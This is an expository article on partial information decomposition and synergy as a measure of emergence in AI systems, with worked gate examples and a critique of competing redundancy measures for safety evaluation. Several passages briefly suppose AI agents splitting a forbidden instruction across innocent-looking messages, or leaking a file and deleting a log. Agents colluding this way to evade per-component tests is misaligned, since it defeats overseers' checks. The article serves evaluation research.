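# Partial Information Decomposition as a measure of emergence in AI systems, and its use in safety evaluation

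## Emergence as information that no single part carries

Partial Information Decomposition (PID) is a method in information theory for dividing up the information that several parts of a system carry about an outcome. Some of that information is available from any of the parts, some from one part only, and the rest only from the parts taken together. This last share is called synergy, and some researchers now propose it as a definition of emergence, the old idea that a whole can be more than the sum of its parts.

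Suppose an AI system consists of two models that send each other messages. An evaluator tests each model separately, and both pass. The pair might still do something that neither test showed, so the evaluator would like to know how much of the pair's behaviour the separate tests could not have caught even in principle. PID measures that amount in bits.

### Bits, sources and atoms

The starting point is entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty. For a variable Y that takes each value y with probability p(y), it is

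H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.81 bits, since a guesser who always bets on heads will usually be right, and a two-headed coin has none. Mutual information is the drop in entropy that comes from learning something else:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for an observer who knows X. It equals zero exactly when the two variables are independent, and it picks up every kind of dependence, where a correlation coefficient can miss the ones that do not follow a line.

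That works well for one variable against another but badly for two against a third. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down et al., 2026) illustrates why with a pair of letters. In one case, the first letter holds an encrypted message and the second holds the key, so neither alone gives the recipient any of the message. In the other case, both letters hold the same message in plain text, so the second adds nothing. Classical information theory has no quantity that measures these two effects separately when a system contains some of each.

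Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed PID to separate them. The letters are the sources, X₁ and X₂, and the message is the target, Y. Two sources give four terms, called atoms. Redundant information (Red) is what each source carries alone. Unique information (Un₁ and Un₂) is what one source carries and the other does not. Synergistic information (Syn) is what the two give together and neither gives alone. Three equations tie the atoms to quantities that one can estimate from data:

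I(X₁; Y) = Red + Un₁

I(X₂; Y) = Red + Un₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

*Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) defines each atom of information by which totals include it. With two sources, there are three totals: the information each source carries about the outcome on its own, and the information both carry jointly. Redundancy is included in all three, each source's unique information in that source's total and the joint total, and synergy only in the joint total. A test that relates one part at a time to the outcome therefore cannot detect synergy, however many runs the evaluator collects.

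The trouble is that there are three equations and four unknowns. Call the redundancy r, and everything else follows:

Un₁ = I(X₁; Y) − r

Un₂ = I(X₂; Y) − r

Syn = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − I(X₁; Y) − I(X₂; Y) + r

For fixed values of the three totals, each extra bit of redundancy implies an extra bit of synergy. The totals therefore determine synergy minus redundancy, but not the amount of either. Researchers had long used this difference under the name interaction information. Williams and Beer give an example with half a bit of each, where the difference is zero and the system appears to have neither.

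The same three totals can fit different decompositions, as two arrangements of the letters show. Let the target be the answers to two unrelated yes-or-no questions, each a fair coin flip to the recipient. In the first arrangement, each letter holds one of the answers. In the second, both letters hold the first answer in plain text, the first letter also holds the second answer in encrypted form, and the second letter also holds the key. In both arrangements, each letter alone gives 1 bit and the two together give 2. Most people would call the first arrangement two bits of unique information and the second arrangement one bit of redundancy plus one of synergy.

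More data will not help, because even an evaluator who knew every probability exactly would have one equation too few to determine the atoms. Someone has to define one of them, usually redundancy. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches since 2010, with no consensus. The definitions can disagree even on very simple logic gates, and with three or more sources, some of the properties people want from a definition contradict one another.

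### The exclusive-or gate

One case leaves little to argue about. The exclusive-or gate, XOR, has two binary inputs and outputs 1 when they differ.

| X₁ | X₂ | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the inputs are independent fair coin flips, so the four rows are equally likely. Two of them end in 1, so H(Y) = 1 bit. If an observer sees that X₁ is 0, the first two rows remain, one with output 0 and one with output 1, and the observer is as uncertain about Y as before. The same is true if X₁ is 1, so H(Y|X₁) is also 1 bit and I(X₁; Y) = 1 − 1 = 0. By symmetry, I(X₂; Y) = 0. An observer who sees both inputs knows the output, so H(Y|X₁, X₂) = 0 and I(X₁, X₂; Y) = 1 bit.

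Put these into the equations. Red + Un₁ = 0, and if no atom can be negative, both are zero. The second equation disposes of Un₂ in the same way, and the third becomes 0 + 0 + 0 + Syn = 1. The synergy is 1 bit, all of the information there is. *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) treats XOR as the canonical case of synergy for this reason, and the answer does not depend on which redundancy function one prefers, so long as that function keeps the atoms non-negative. (Some later ones do not. Their defenders read a negative atom as misinformation about the target.)

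XOR is a small example of the worst case for an evaluator. She could compare each input separately with the output over a million runs and find no relationship. If the XOR had a third input, comparing each pair of inputs with the output would also reveal nothing.

### Synergy as a test for emergence

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, October 2026) proposes making this the standard for the whole field. Riedl and Rosas object that AI researchers use "emergence" or "synergy" for very different things: attention heads (the components of a language model that draw information from earlier words in the text) that work together, groups of agents that outperform any member, and people who do better with an AI than either does alone. Without a shared criterion, researchers cannot compare or properly dispute such claims. Their criterion is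 that behaviour is "emergent only if it carries synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes."

"Only if" makes synergy a necessary condition for emergence, so a system whose parts carry no synergistic information about the outcome is not emergent. It doesn't make synergy sufficient. If any synergy were enough, even XOR, a simple logic gate, would count as emergent. Riedl and Rosas are not consistent on this, because when they discuss human-AI teams they write as though positive synergy were sufficient.

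That example still shows how the argument works in practice. The sources are a person and an AI, and the target is the outcome of their joint work on a question. Riedl and Rosas infer synergy indirectly, by trying to show that the other atoms cannot account for the gain. On questions the AI could not solve alone, its unique information should be close to zero, yet people with access to it still did better than they had on their own. On questions that were hard for the person, redundancy should also be small, and people switched from a wrong solo answer to a right joint one 31–38% of the time, against 17–19% on the easiest questions. Riedl and Rosas argue that the remaining gain is synergy. They accept that the AI may only have reminded the person of something they already knew, and count this as synergy too, because the knowledge shows up in the outcome only when both parties are present.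 This follows from the definition, but most people take "emergence" to mean a good deal more.

### The other meaning: a jump with scale

Readers who know the term "emergence" from AI research probably know it in a different sense. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3's score stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, and Google's PaLM beat chance only at 540 billion parameters. The safety concern was that if abilities arrive without warning, dangerous ones might too.

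In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose an answer is L tokens long, the model gets each one right with probability p, and only a perfect answer earns credit. The expected score is then roughly p to the power L. If p climbs steadily from 0.5 to 0.9 as models grow, the score on a five-token answer rises from 3% to 59%, and most of the rise comes late. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same GPT-3 outputs by the number of wrong tokens and got a smooth curve. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring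 can hide gradual progress, but they thought this did not fully explain the jumps.

The choice of metric does not explain every jump in ability. Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities, and later work found jumps that remain when the metric is changed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models trained from different random starting points fall into separate clusters on an addition task, even under a continuous score. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small language models of five sizes, using ten random starts for each size, and tracked the probability that each model gave to the correct next token during training. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, that probability stayed very small and then rose sharply between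 two consecutive saved checkpoints, at a different point in each run.

All of this concerns how performance changes as a model grows or trains, whereas synergy concerns how information is spread across the parts of one system at one size. The two are easy to confuse, and Schaeffer did so in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from the university's AI institute, saying of larger models that there was no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". The experiments had compared models of different sizes under different scores but had not divided any model into parts, so they had no bearing on that claim. Synergy can exist without a jump in performance, as in XOR, which has one bit of synergy but no scale to vary. Performance can also jump without synergy when one component of a system suddenly improves.

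A sudden jump in performance may sometimes coincide with synergy. In the repetition task, Baherwani and colleagues found that the jump needed two attention heads at once, one that attends to the previous token and one that copies. Synergy seems likely in a case like this. However, their evidence comes from transplanting attention patterns between checkpoints, which doesn't give an amount of synergy in bits.

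### What the number depends on

Riedl and Rosas overstate an advantage of their definition when they say it "does not hinge on how performance is scored". The score is often the target, so a coarser score changes the target. For example, if two fair coins are flipped and Y is the number of heads, each coin gives 0.5 bits about Y and the two together give 1.5, so synergy exceeds redundancy by 0.5 bits. If the same flips are scored pass or fail, with a pass only for two heads, the excess falls to 0.19 bits.

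The same example shows that a system can have synergy without being sophisticated. Adding two coin flips produces at least half a bit of synergy under any definition with non-negative atoms. *Statistical Dark Matter* (2026) makes the more general point that synergy is prevalent among all possible probability distributions, though whether it is equally prevalent in real systems is an open question.

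Synergy also depends on how the inputs are distributed. If the second input to the XOR gate is 1 three times out of four, the first input alone gives 0.19 bits about the output, and the synergy drops to 0.81 bits. If the second input is always 1, the output is the opposite of the first input and there is no synergy, even though the gate hasn't changed. The synergy an evaluator measures therefore depends on the test set as well as the system, and a narrow test set can reduce it to zero.

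Synergy also depends on what counts as a part. If both inputs of the XOR gate are treated as a single part, there is no synergy to measure, because synergy requires at least two parts. In a language model, a part could be a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer, and Riedl and Rosas say that the theory does not settle which. They also warn against inferring mechanism from the result, because the atoms describe how variables behave together. A claim about what produces that behaviour needs an intervention, such as disabling a component.

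Synergy does not measure harm. A bank that splits a vault code between two employees can have the same synergy as a pair of agents that splits a forbidden instruction between two innocent-looking messages. If one agent carries the whole instruction, the harm is just as great but the synergy may be zero, although an ordinary test of that agent might find it. An evaluator therefore needs to measure synergy about a specific harmful outcome, Y, which she must choose beforehand, so the calculation won't identify a harm she hasn't thought of.

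## Two simple gates on which the definitions disagree

After choosing the parts, the test set and the harmful outcome, an evaluator still has to choose a redundancy function to calculate synergy. Two gates simple enough to work out by hand show how much the result depends on that choice. For the AND gate, two published definitions give 0.5 and 0.311 bits of synergy. For a gate that copies its two inputs, synergy is either 1 bit or 0 bits, depending on the definition.

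Both of these gates have only two sources, and several consistent definitions of PID give different answers for them. So PID is not settled for two sources, though people sometimes say that the problems start with three.

### Four definitions

A definition can start from any atom, because the other three then follow from the equations. *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain and information loss* (Chicharro and Panzeri, 2016) lists measures that start from redundancy, from unique information and from synergy. The four definitions below include at least one of each kind.

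**I_min.** Williams and Beer noticed that two sources can give the same amount of information on average while being informative about different outcomes. They therefore begin with what a source X tells an observer about one particular outcome y:

I(Y=y; X) = Σₓ p(x|y) [log₂ 1/p(y) − log₂ 1/p(y|x)].

The quantity log₂ 1/p(y) is the surprise of y, which is large for rare outcomes, and the bracket is the drop in that surprise for someone who knows X. For each outcome, I_min takes the smaller of the two sources' values, and then it averages over outcomes:

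Red = Σ_y p(y) min{I(Y=y; X₁), I(Y=y; X₂)}.

**MMI.** Minimum mutual information averages first and takes the minimum afterwards:

Red = min{I(X₁; Y), I(X₂; Y)}.

Two sources cannot share more information than the weaker one has, and MMI assumes they share exactly that much. The weaker source therefore never has unique information. The formula comes from *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing in static and dynamical Gaussian systems* (Barrett, 2014), which showed that for a broad class of systems with normally distributed variables, the definitions available at the time all reduced to it.

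I_min and MMI give different results on an example from Williams and Beer. The target is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The first source shows whether it is 2, and the second shows whether it is 1. Each source gives 0.918 bits about the target, so the redundancy under MMI is 0.918 bits. I_min instead uses the less informative source for each target value. When the target is 2, for example, the first source identifies it, while the second only narrows three options down to two. The less informative source gives the same amount for every target value, so the redundancy under I_min is log₂ 3 − log₂ 2 = 0.585 bits. The synergy is 0.333 bits under I_min and 0.667 bits under MMI.

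**BROJA.** This measure takes its name from the initials of its five authors, Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*. They imagine someone who has to choose an action whose reward depends on the target, and who may look at one source before choosing. A source has unique information if there is at least one such bet on which it is more useful than the other source. Whether such a bet exists depends only on how each source relates to the target by itself, so Bertschinger and colleagues require that the amount of unique information depend on nothing else. They consider every joint distribution Q that keeps the true probabilities for the pair (X₁, Y) and for the pair (X₂, Y) but leaves the rest free, and define

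Un₁ = min_Q I_Q(X₁; Y | X₂).

I_Q(X₁; Y | X₂) is the information about Y that X₁ would add for an observer who already knows X₂, if Q were the true distribution. It normally consists of unique information plus synergy. Minimising it removes as much synergy as the fixed pairs allow, and BROJA counts the remainder as unique.

**Synergistic disclosure.** Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *An operational information decomposition via synergistic disclosure*, start from synergy and borrow a question from data privacy. Suppose someone holds both X₁ and X₂ and wants to publish a signal V that is as informative as possible about Y without revealing anything about X₁ or anything about X₂. The synergy is how much V can tell:

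Syn = max I(V; Y), over all signals V made from X₁ and X₂ with I(V; X₁) = I(V; X₂) = 0.

For the exclusive-or gate, the holder can publish the output, which reveals nothing about either input alone. The synergy is therefore 1 bit, as it is under the other three definitions.

### The AND gate

An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. With fair, independent inputs, that happens a quarter of the time, so H(Y) = 0.811 bits. The two inputs together determine the output, so I(X₁, X₂; Y) is also 0.811 bits.

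An observer who sees only X₁ knows that the output is 0 when X₁ is 0. When X₁ is 1, the output equals the other input, a fair coin flip, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains. The average remaining uncertainty is half a bit, so I(X₁; Y) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. The second input gives the same amount.

The calculation for MMI is short:

Red = min{0.311, 0.311} = 0.311

Un₁ = Un₂ = 0.311 − 0.311 = 0

Syn = 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5

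I_min gives the same values. Each input provides 1 bit about the outcome 1 and 0.082 bits about the outcome 0. Since the inputs are interchangeable, these are also the minimums, and their weighted average is ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 0.082 = 0.311.

BROJA gives the same values for a different reason. The table shows the true probabilities of the AND gate next to those under an alternative distribution Q.

| X₁ | X₂ | Y | True probability | Probability under Q |
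|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Q no longer describes an AND gate, because two inputs of 1 sometimes produce a 0, but it preserves the joint probabilities of each input with the output. Under Q the inputs are always equal, so once one is known, the other adds no information about the output. The minimum is therefore zero and neither input has unique information, which leaves 0.311 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy.

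The same table shows why some researchers dislike BROJA. The real inputs are independent, but the calculation uses a distribution in which they are identical. Liardi and colleagues report the criticism that BROJA overstates redundancy by inflating the correlation between sources in this way. They also report the objection that the betting argument considers only one decision-maker at a time, and that unique information can depend on more than the two pairs in a broader game-theoretic setting. Even so, *Unique Information and Secret Key Agreement* (2018) calls BROJA perhaps the most widely accepted and used of the measures.

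Synergistic disclosure gives a smaller number. Rosas and colleagues proved that when the inputs are two independent fair coins, the best signal V is always their exclusive-or, whatever the target. Here V shows whether the inputs differ. Half the time they do, and the output is certainly 0. Otherwise they are both 0 or both 1 with equal probability, and the output is a fair coin flip. The uncertainty that remains is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 bits, so

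Syn = I(V; Y) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311.

The gap between 0.5 and 0.311 arises because the two definitions count different information as synergy. Under MMI, synergy is everything the pair provides beyond the better single input. Disclosure counts only what the holder could reveal while keeping each input secret, and much of the information that the two inputs provide about an AND gate's output does not meet that condition. For example, announcing that the output is 1 reveals that both inputs are 1.

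Only the synergy is comparable. Rosas and colleagues put the other 0.5 bits into a term that loosely corresponds to redundancy and assign none to unique information. The 0.5 bits cannot be redundancy in the ordinary sense, because each input alone provides only 0.311 bits about the output. The terms of the disclosure decomposition add up to the correct total, but they do not satisfy the equations for single sources.

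### The two-bit copy

The second gate does even less than AND. Its inputs are again two independent fair coins, and its output is the pair of them side by side:

| X₁ | X₂ | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 00 |
| 0 | 1 | 01 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 11 |

The output has four equally likely values, so H(Y) = 2 bits. Each input alone gives 1 bit about the output, and together they give 2. Most people would say that each input carries one bit of its own.

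MMI instead gives a redundancy of 1 bit, because each input shares 1 bit with the output and MMI takes the smaller of the two values. Neither input then has any unique information, and the synergy is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. I_min gives the same result. For each of the four outcomes, either input alone raises the outcome's probability from a quarter to a half, which is 1 bit of information. The minimum is therefore 1 bit for every outcome, and so is the average.

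BROJA gives the intuitive answer of one unique bit from each input, with no redundancy or synergy. Because the output contains both inputs, the distribution of (X₁, Y) already fixes the joint distribution of X₁, X₂ and Y. The true distribution is therefore the only candidate for Q in the minimisation, and each input adds exactly 1 bit about Y to someone who already knows the other.

Under synergistic disclosure, the synergy is 1 bit, because the holder can publish whether the two coins match, which gives information about the output but reveals nothing about either coin alone.

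| Synergy, in bits | AND gate | Two-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| I_min | 0.5 | 1 |
| MMI | 0.5 | 1 |
| BROJA | 0.5 | 0 |
| Synergistic disclosure | 0.311 | 1 |

### The identity property

Shortly after Williams and Beer published I_min, Malte Harder and colleagues proposed a requirement that rules out its answer to the copy gate. If the target is a copy of the two sources, they argued, then the redundancy must equal the mutual information between the sources:

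Red(X₁, X₂; (X₁, X₂)) = I(X₁; X₂).

The identity property requires two sources' redundancy about the pair they form to equal their mutual information. Independent coins have no mutual information, so their redundancy about the pair must be zero, and so must their synergy. BROJA has this property, but I_min and MMI do not.

The main argument for it is that I_min and MMI compare amounts of information and ignore its content. Two people who have each read a different page of a letter may know equally much, but they don't know the same thing. Liardi and colleagues give an example with two time series, each of which depends heavily on its own past and hardly at all on the other's. With the past of each series as a source and their joint future as the target, one would expect mostly unique information. An extreme case is two agents that never communicate and that each pick one of two moves at random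 at the start and repeat it forever. Their current and next moves form a two-bit copy, and MMI would assign them a full bit of synergy.

One argument against the identity property starts from the fact that relabeling outcomes does not change entropy or mutual information, so the four values of Y could just as well be A, B, C and D. With those labels, Y no longer has one visible half that belongs to X₁ and another that belongs to X₂. According to Liardi and colleagues, Conor Finn and Joseph Lizier argue that independent inputs can happen to rule out the same share of the possibilities. If the outcome is A and the observer only wants to know whether it is A, each input rules out half of the probability, so the two are equally helpful.

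That objection applies to the picture of two halves but not to the betting argument. Suppose X₁ distinguishes A and B from C and D. The person who can see X₁ then has the advantage in a bet on which of those two groups contains the outcome, whatever the letters stand for. The person who can see X₂ has the advantage in a different bet. By that test both inputs have unique information, but MMI assigns them none.

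A harder problem for the identity property is that adding information to the target can reduce both synergy and redundancy, which is strange. *Reconsidering unique information* (Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) compares two targets for an exclusive-or gate, the output and the pair of inputs. The inputs have 1 bit of synergy about the output. The pair determines the output, so it contains all the information in the output and more, yet the identity property requires the synergy about the pair to be zero. With an AND gate, redundancy also falls. BROJA gives 0.311 bits of redundancy about the output, because an observer who sees a 0 on either input can conclude that the output is 0, but it gives none about the pair.

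Suppose two agents each send a one-bit message, and harm follows if the messages differ. An evaluator who takes the harm as her target finds 1 bit of synergy. If she instead takes a log of both messages as her target, BROJA gives zero synergy, even though she can tell from the log whether harm follows.

For safety work, zero synergy seems the better answer on the copy gate. An evaluator wants to know what she would miss by testing parts separately, and here she would miss nothing, because testing each input against the target would determine the whole joint distribution. Bertschinger and colleagues require that the two separate source-target relations alone never be enough to establish that synergy is present. Among non-negative measures whose unique information depends only on those relations, BROJA is the only one that meets this requirement. With three sources, however, the identity property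 conflicts with the demand that no atom be negative.

### Why more redundancy means more synergy

The copy gate has 1 bit of both atoms under MMI and none of either under BROJA. The equations for two sources make this unavoidable. Subtracting the two single-source equations from the joint one cancels the unique terms, which gives

Syn = Red + I(X₁, X₂; Y) − I(X₁; Y) − I(X₂; Y).

A function that overstates redundancy by 0.2 bits therefore also overstates synergy by 0.2 bits and understates each source's unique information by 0.2 bits.

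It is easy to think of MMI as a conservative choice. The formula contains a minimum, and a large estimate of redundancy sounds as if it should leave less room for synergy. In fact it does the reverse. If unique information cannot be negative, redundancy can never exceed the information in the weaker source, which is exactly the value that MMI assigns. Riedl and Rosas themselves describe MMI as an upper bound on redundancy, and by the equation above it is an upper bound on synergy too. Substituting it in gives

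Syn = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − max{I(X₁; Y), I(X₂; Y)},

the largest synergy that any decomposition with non-negative atoms allows. For the AND gate, the possible values run from 0.189 bits, if there is no redundancy, up to 0.5. For the copy gate they run from 0 to 1. MMI is at the top both times, and it always will be.

Some of the other definitions also fall into a fixed order. I_min averages the smaller of the two sources' values for each outcome, while MMI takes the smaller of the two sources' averages, so I_min redundancy never exceeds MMI redundancy. Bertschinger and colleagues proved that BROJA gives the least redundancy and the least synergy of any non-negative, continuous measure whose unique information depends only on how each source relates to the target. I_min and MMI both belong to that class, so in every two-source system BROJA synergy is at most I_min synergy, which is at most MMI synergy.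 Rosas and colleagues showed that disclosure never exceeds MMI synergy either. Disclosure can be above or below BROJA synergy, and the two gates provide one example of each.

Whether the highest value is the cautious one depends on which error the evaluator wants to avoid. If she wants to claim that a system is emergent, she should prefer a definition that makes the claim hard to support, and MMI makes it easiest. If she is screening for joint behaviour that separate tests could miss, she may accept false alarms, and MMI has the advantage that when it gives zero, every other non-negative definition does too.

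### Choosing a function

Riedl and Rosas consider PID still usable despite the disagreement. They say that many of the definitions agree in practical scenarios, that none is best for every purpose, and that researchers should choose one to suit the data and the problem.

Their evidence for agreement is the 2020 paper on disclosure by Rosas and colleagues, who generated random probability distributions and computed the synergy of each under several definitions. I_min, BROJA and two others all correlated with one another above 0.94. The new disclosure measure correlated with these four at only about 0.70. The comparison did not include MMI.

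That is good evidence that several definitions will usually rank systems in a similar order. It is weaker evidence about practice, because random distributions are not data from working systems, and a system whose parts mostly continue what they were doing closely resembles the copy gate. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the amounts agree, since the correlation would be perfect even if one measure were always double another. Differences in amount matter when a test of emergence depends on whether synergy is above zero, because MMI and BROJA disagree about that on the copy gate.

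The kind of data can sometimes settle the choice. For two normally distributed sources and a target that is a single number, Liardi and colleagues note that I_min, MMI and BROJA all coincide, so an evaluator can use the simplest. This stops being true in general when the target has several dimensions. *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form* (2026) gives an exact formula that shows why. It contains one number λᵢ for each dimension of the target:

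Un₁ = ½ Σᵢ max(log₂ λᵢ, 0)

Un₂ = ½ Σᵢ max(−log₂ λᵢ, 0)

With one dimension there is only one λ, which cannot be both above and below 1, so at most one source has unique information, as is always the case under MMI. With two dimensions, one source can be more informative about the first and the other about the second. Both then have unique information that MMI would count as redundancy.

With the formula, BROJA also no longer needs a numerical search on such data, which was a practical reason to avoid it. Discrete variables still require the search, but software handles moderate cases well. *BROJA-2PID* (2018) tested a solver on copy gates whose inputs had up to 100 values each, and the solver's estimates of unique information were off by at most a hundred-millionth of a percent.

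Riedl and Rosas also recommend robustness tests, but repeating an analysis with a second function is informative only if that function could give a different answer. Riedl checked the results of his study of language-model agents with I_min and MMI, which agree on both of the gates above. When Liardi and colleagues grouped 19 measures by their mathematical properties, these two also fell in the same tight cluster, and BROJA in a different one. Riedl's check therefore could not have caught an error that both functions share, such as finding synergy between agents that only repeat themselves.

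A measure from another family makes a better check. If an evaluator finds synergy with both MMI and BROJA, the finding does not come from treating independent pieces of information as shared. If BROJA gives zero, her result depends on the definition, and she can report that. BROJA fully decomposes information from only two sources, so for larger systems she has to group the parts into two or find another measure.

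## Three sources: where the requirements contradict one another

BROJA cannot keep all of its properties when extended to three or more sources within Williams and Beer's scheme, because some of those properties contradict one another once there are three sources.

An evaluator of a three-part system can estimate 7 totals: the information about the target from each part, from each pair of parts, and from all three. As before, each atom is defined by which totals include it. There are now 18 atoms, so the evaluator has 7 equations for 18 unknowns, and a redundancy function has to supply the other 11 values.

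### The redundancy lattice

Williams and Beer label each atom with the groups of sources that are enough to obtain it. Suppose X₁ holds a password in plain text, X₂ holds it in encrypted form, and X₃ holds the key. The password belongs to the atom {1}{23}, because X₁ is enough to obtain it and so are X₂ and X₃ together, but neither X₂ nor X₃ is enough alone.

No group in a label may contain another. If source 1 is enough alone, then sources 1 and 2 together are enough as well, so {1}{12} would describe the same atom as {1}. Mathematicians call a set of groups with this property an antichain. Three sources have 18 of them:

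| Enough to obtain the information | Labels |
|---|---|
| Any one source | {1}{2}{3} |
| Either of two sources | {1}{2}, {1}{3}, {2}{3} |
| One source, or the other two together | {1}{23}, {2}{13}, {3}{12} |
| One particular source | {1}, {2}, {3} |
| Any two sources together | {12}{13}{23} |
| Either of two pairs | {12}{13}, {12}{23}, {13}{23} |
| One particular pair | {12}, {13}, {23} |
| Only all three together | {123} |

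The labels form a lattice, which ranks atoms by how easy they are to obtain, with the easiest at the bottom. One label lies below another if every group in the higher label contains a group from the lower one. For example, {1}{2} lies below {1}{23}, because {1} contains {1} and {23} contains {2}. Anyone who can obtain the higher atom can therefore also obtain the lower one. Some pairs of labels, such as {1} and {2}, are not ranked relative to each other.

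The redundancy between several groups therefore consists of the atom with that label and all the atoms below it. If Π stands for the size of an atom, then

Red(X₁, X₂X₃) = Π{1}{2}{3} + Π{1}{2} + Π{1}{3} + Π{1}{23}.

This makes it possible to calculate the atoms from the bottom up:

1. Nothing lies below {1}{2}{3}, so Π{1}{2}{3} = Red(X₁, X₂, X₃).
2. Only that atom lies below {1}{2}, so Π{1}{2} = Red(X₁, X₂) − Π{1}{2}{3}.
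3. Three atoms lie below {1}{23}, so Π{1}{23} is Red(X₁, X₂X₃) minus those three.
4. The calculation continues up to Π{123}, which is the total information minus the other 17 atoms.

Seven of the labels contain a single group. By the self-redundancy axiom, the redundancy for each of these is the group's mutual information with the target, since a group shares all of its information with itself. The redundancy function therefore has to supply only the other 11 values.

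The number of atoms grows much faster than the number of totals as sources are added. For n sources, Matthias and colleagues give the number of atoms as the nth Dedekind number minus two.

| Sources | Totals | Atoms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 18 |
| 4 | 15 | 166 |
| 5 | 31 | 7,579 |
| 6 | 63 | 7,828,352 |

Decomposing the information from a team of six agents produces about eight million atoms, too many to inspect. Researchers often decompose two parts at a time and average the results instead, which misses any information that only three or more parts provide together.

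### Three bits that do not fit into two

Rauh and colleagues proved the contradiction in 2014 with a four-state system. The first two sources are independent fair coin flips, the third is their exclusive-or, and the target is all three bits together.

| X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 000 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 011 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 101 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 110 |

Some disk arrays store data on two disks and the exclusive-or of that data on a third, so any one disk can fail without loss. With one bit from each disk as a source, the four possible states are equally likely, so the three sources together give 2 bits about the target. Each source alone gives 1 bit, and any two give both bits because they determine the third. Any two sources are also independent of each other.

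The proof then runs as follows.

1. Since X₁ and X₂ are independent, the **identity property** gives them no redundancy about the pair (X₁, X₂).
2. The target adds only a third bit that this pair already determines, so its four values are the pair's four values under new names. If new names change nothing (**re-encoding invariance**), X₁ and X₂ have no redundancy about the target either. The same argument works for the other two pairs.
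3. Redundancy cannot grow when another source joins the comparison (**monotonicity**), so the three sources together have none. The atoms {1}{2}{3}, {1}{2}, {1}{3} and {2}{3} are all zero.
4. X₂ and X₃ together determine X₁, so they have 1 bit of mutual information with it. The **identity property**, applied to X₁ and the pair (X₂, X₃), makes their redundancy 1 bit. The atoms below {1}{23} are zero, so {1}{23} itself holds 1 bit, and by symmetry so do {2}{13} and {3}{12}.
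5. These three atoms add up to 3 bits, but the total is 2. Some other atom must be negative, which **non-negativity** forbids.

The missing bit is at the atom {12}{13}{23} in the lattice. By monotonicity, the redundancy among the three pairs of sources cannot exceed the total of 2 bits. This redundancy is the sum of that atom and the atoms below it, and those below already add up to 3 bits, so the atom must be −1 bit or less.

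Matthias and colleagues showed in December 2025 that the contradiction follows from weaker assumptions. If no atom is negative, three sources with 1 bit each cannot fit into 2 bits without overlapping, so at least one pair must have some redundancy. Steps 1 and 2 rule that out. This shorter argument needs the identity property only for single, independent sources, and it doesn't need monotonicity as a separate assumption. It also works for more than three sources, since the extra ones play no part in it. Matthias and colleagues also made explicit the assumption of re-encoding invariance, which Rauh and colleagues had used without listing it.

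### The chain rule

One could respond by giving up the identity property, which is a special requirement for PID and has no counterpart in ordinary information theory. The main theorem in the paper by Matthias and colleagues shows that this would leave another conflict in place. It concerns three requirements that all come from ordinary mutual information:

- **Non-negativity.** No atom is below zero.
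- **Re-encoding invariance.** The atoms do not depend on how one writes down the values. Uncertainty about tomorrow's temperature, for example, should be the same in Celsius and in Fahrenheit.
- **The target chain rule.** If the target has two components, A and B, one can take them in turn. The redundancy about both is the redundancy about A plus the redundancy about B for someone who already knows A:

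Red(X₁, X₂; (A, B)) = Red(X₁, X₂; A) + Red(X₁, X₂; B | A).

Mutual information satisfies all three. No PID does, even with two sources.

The proof uses the exclusive-or again. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair coins, let Z be their exclusive-or, and let the target consist of X₁ and Z. If X₁ is taken first, the sources have no redundancy about it, because X₂ gives no information about X₁. Once X₁ is known, source X₁ adds nothing about Z, so the second step has no redundancy either, and the sum is 0.

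If Z is taken first instead, the redundancy about Z is 0, because neither source alone gives any information about it. Once Z is known, either source is enough to work out X₁, so both give the same full bit and the sum is 1. The target contains the same two bits in either order.

Synergy has the same problem. Each source alone gives 1 bit about this target and the two together give 2, so synergy equals redundancy and is also 0 in one order and 1 in the other. Suppose an evaluator's target has two parts, such as whether a pair of agents leaked a file and whether they deleted the log. If she calculates the synergy about one part, then adds the synergy about the other given the first, the total can depend on which part she started with.

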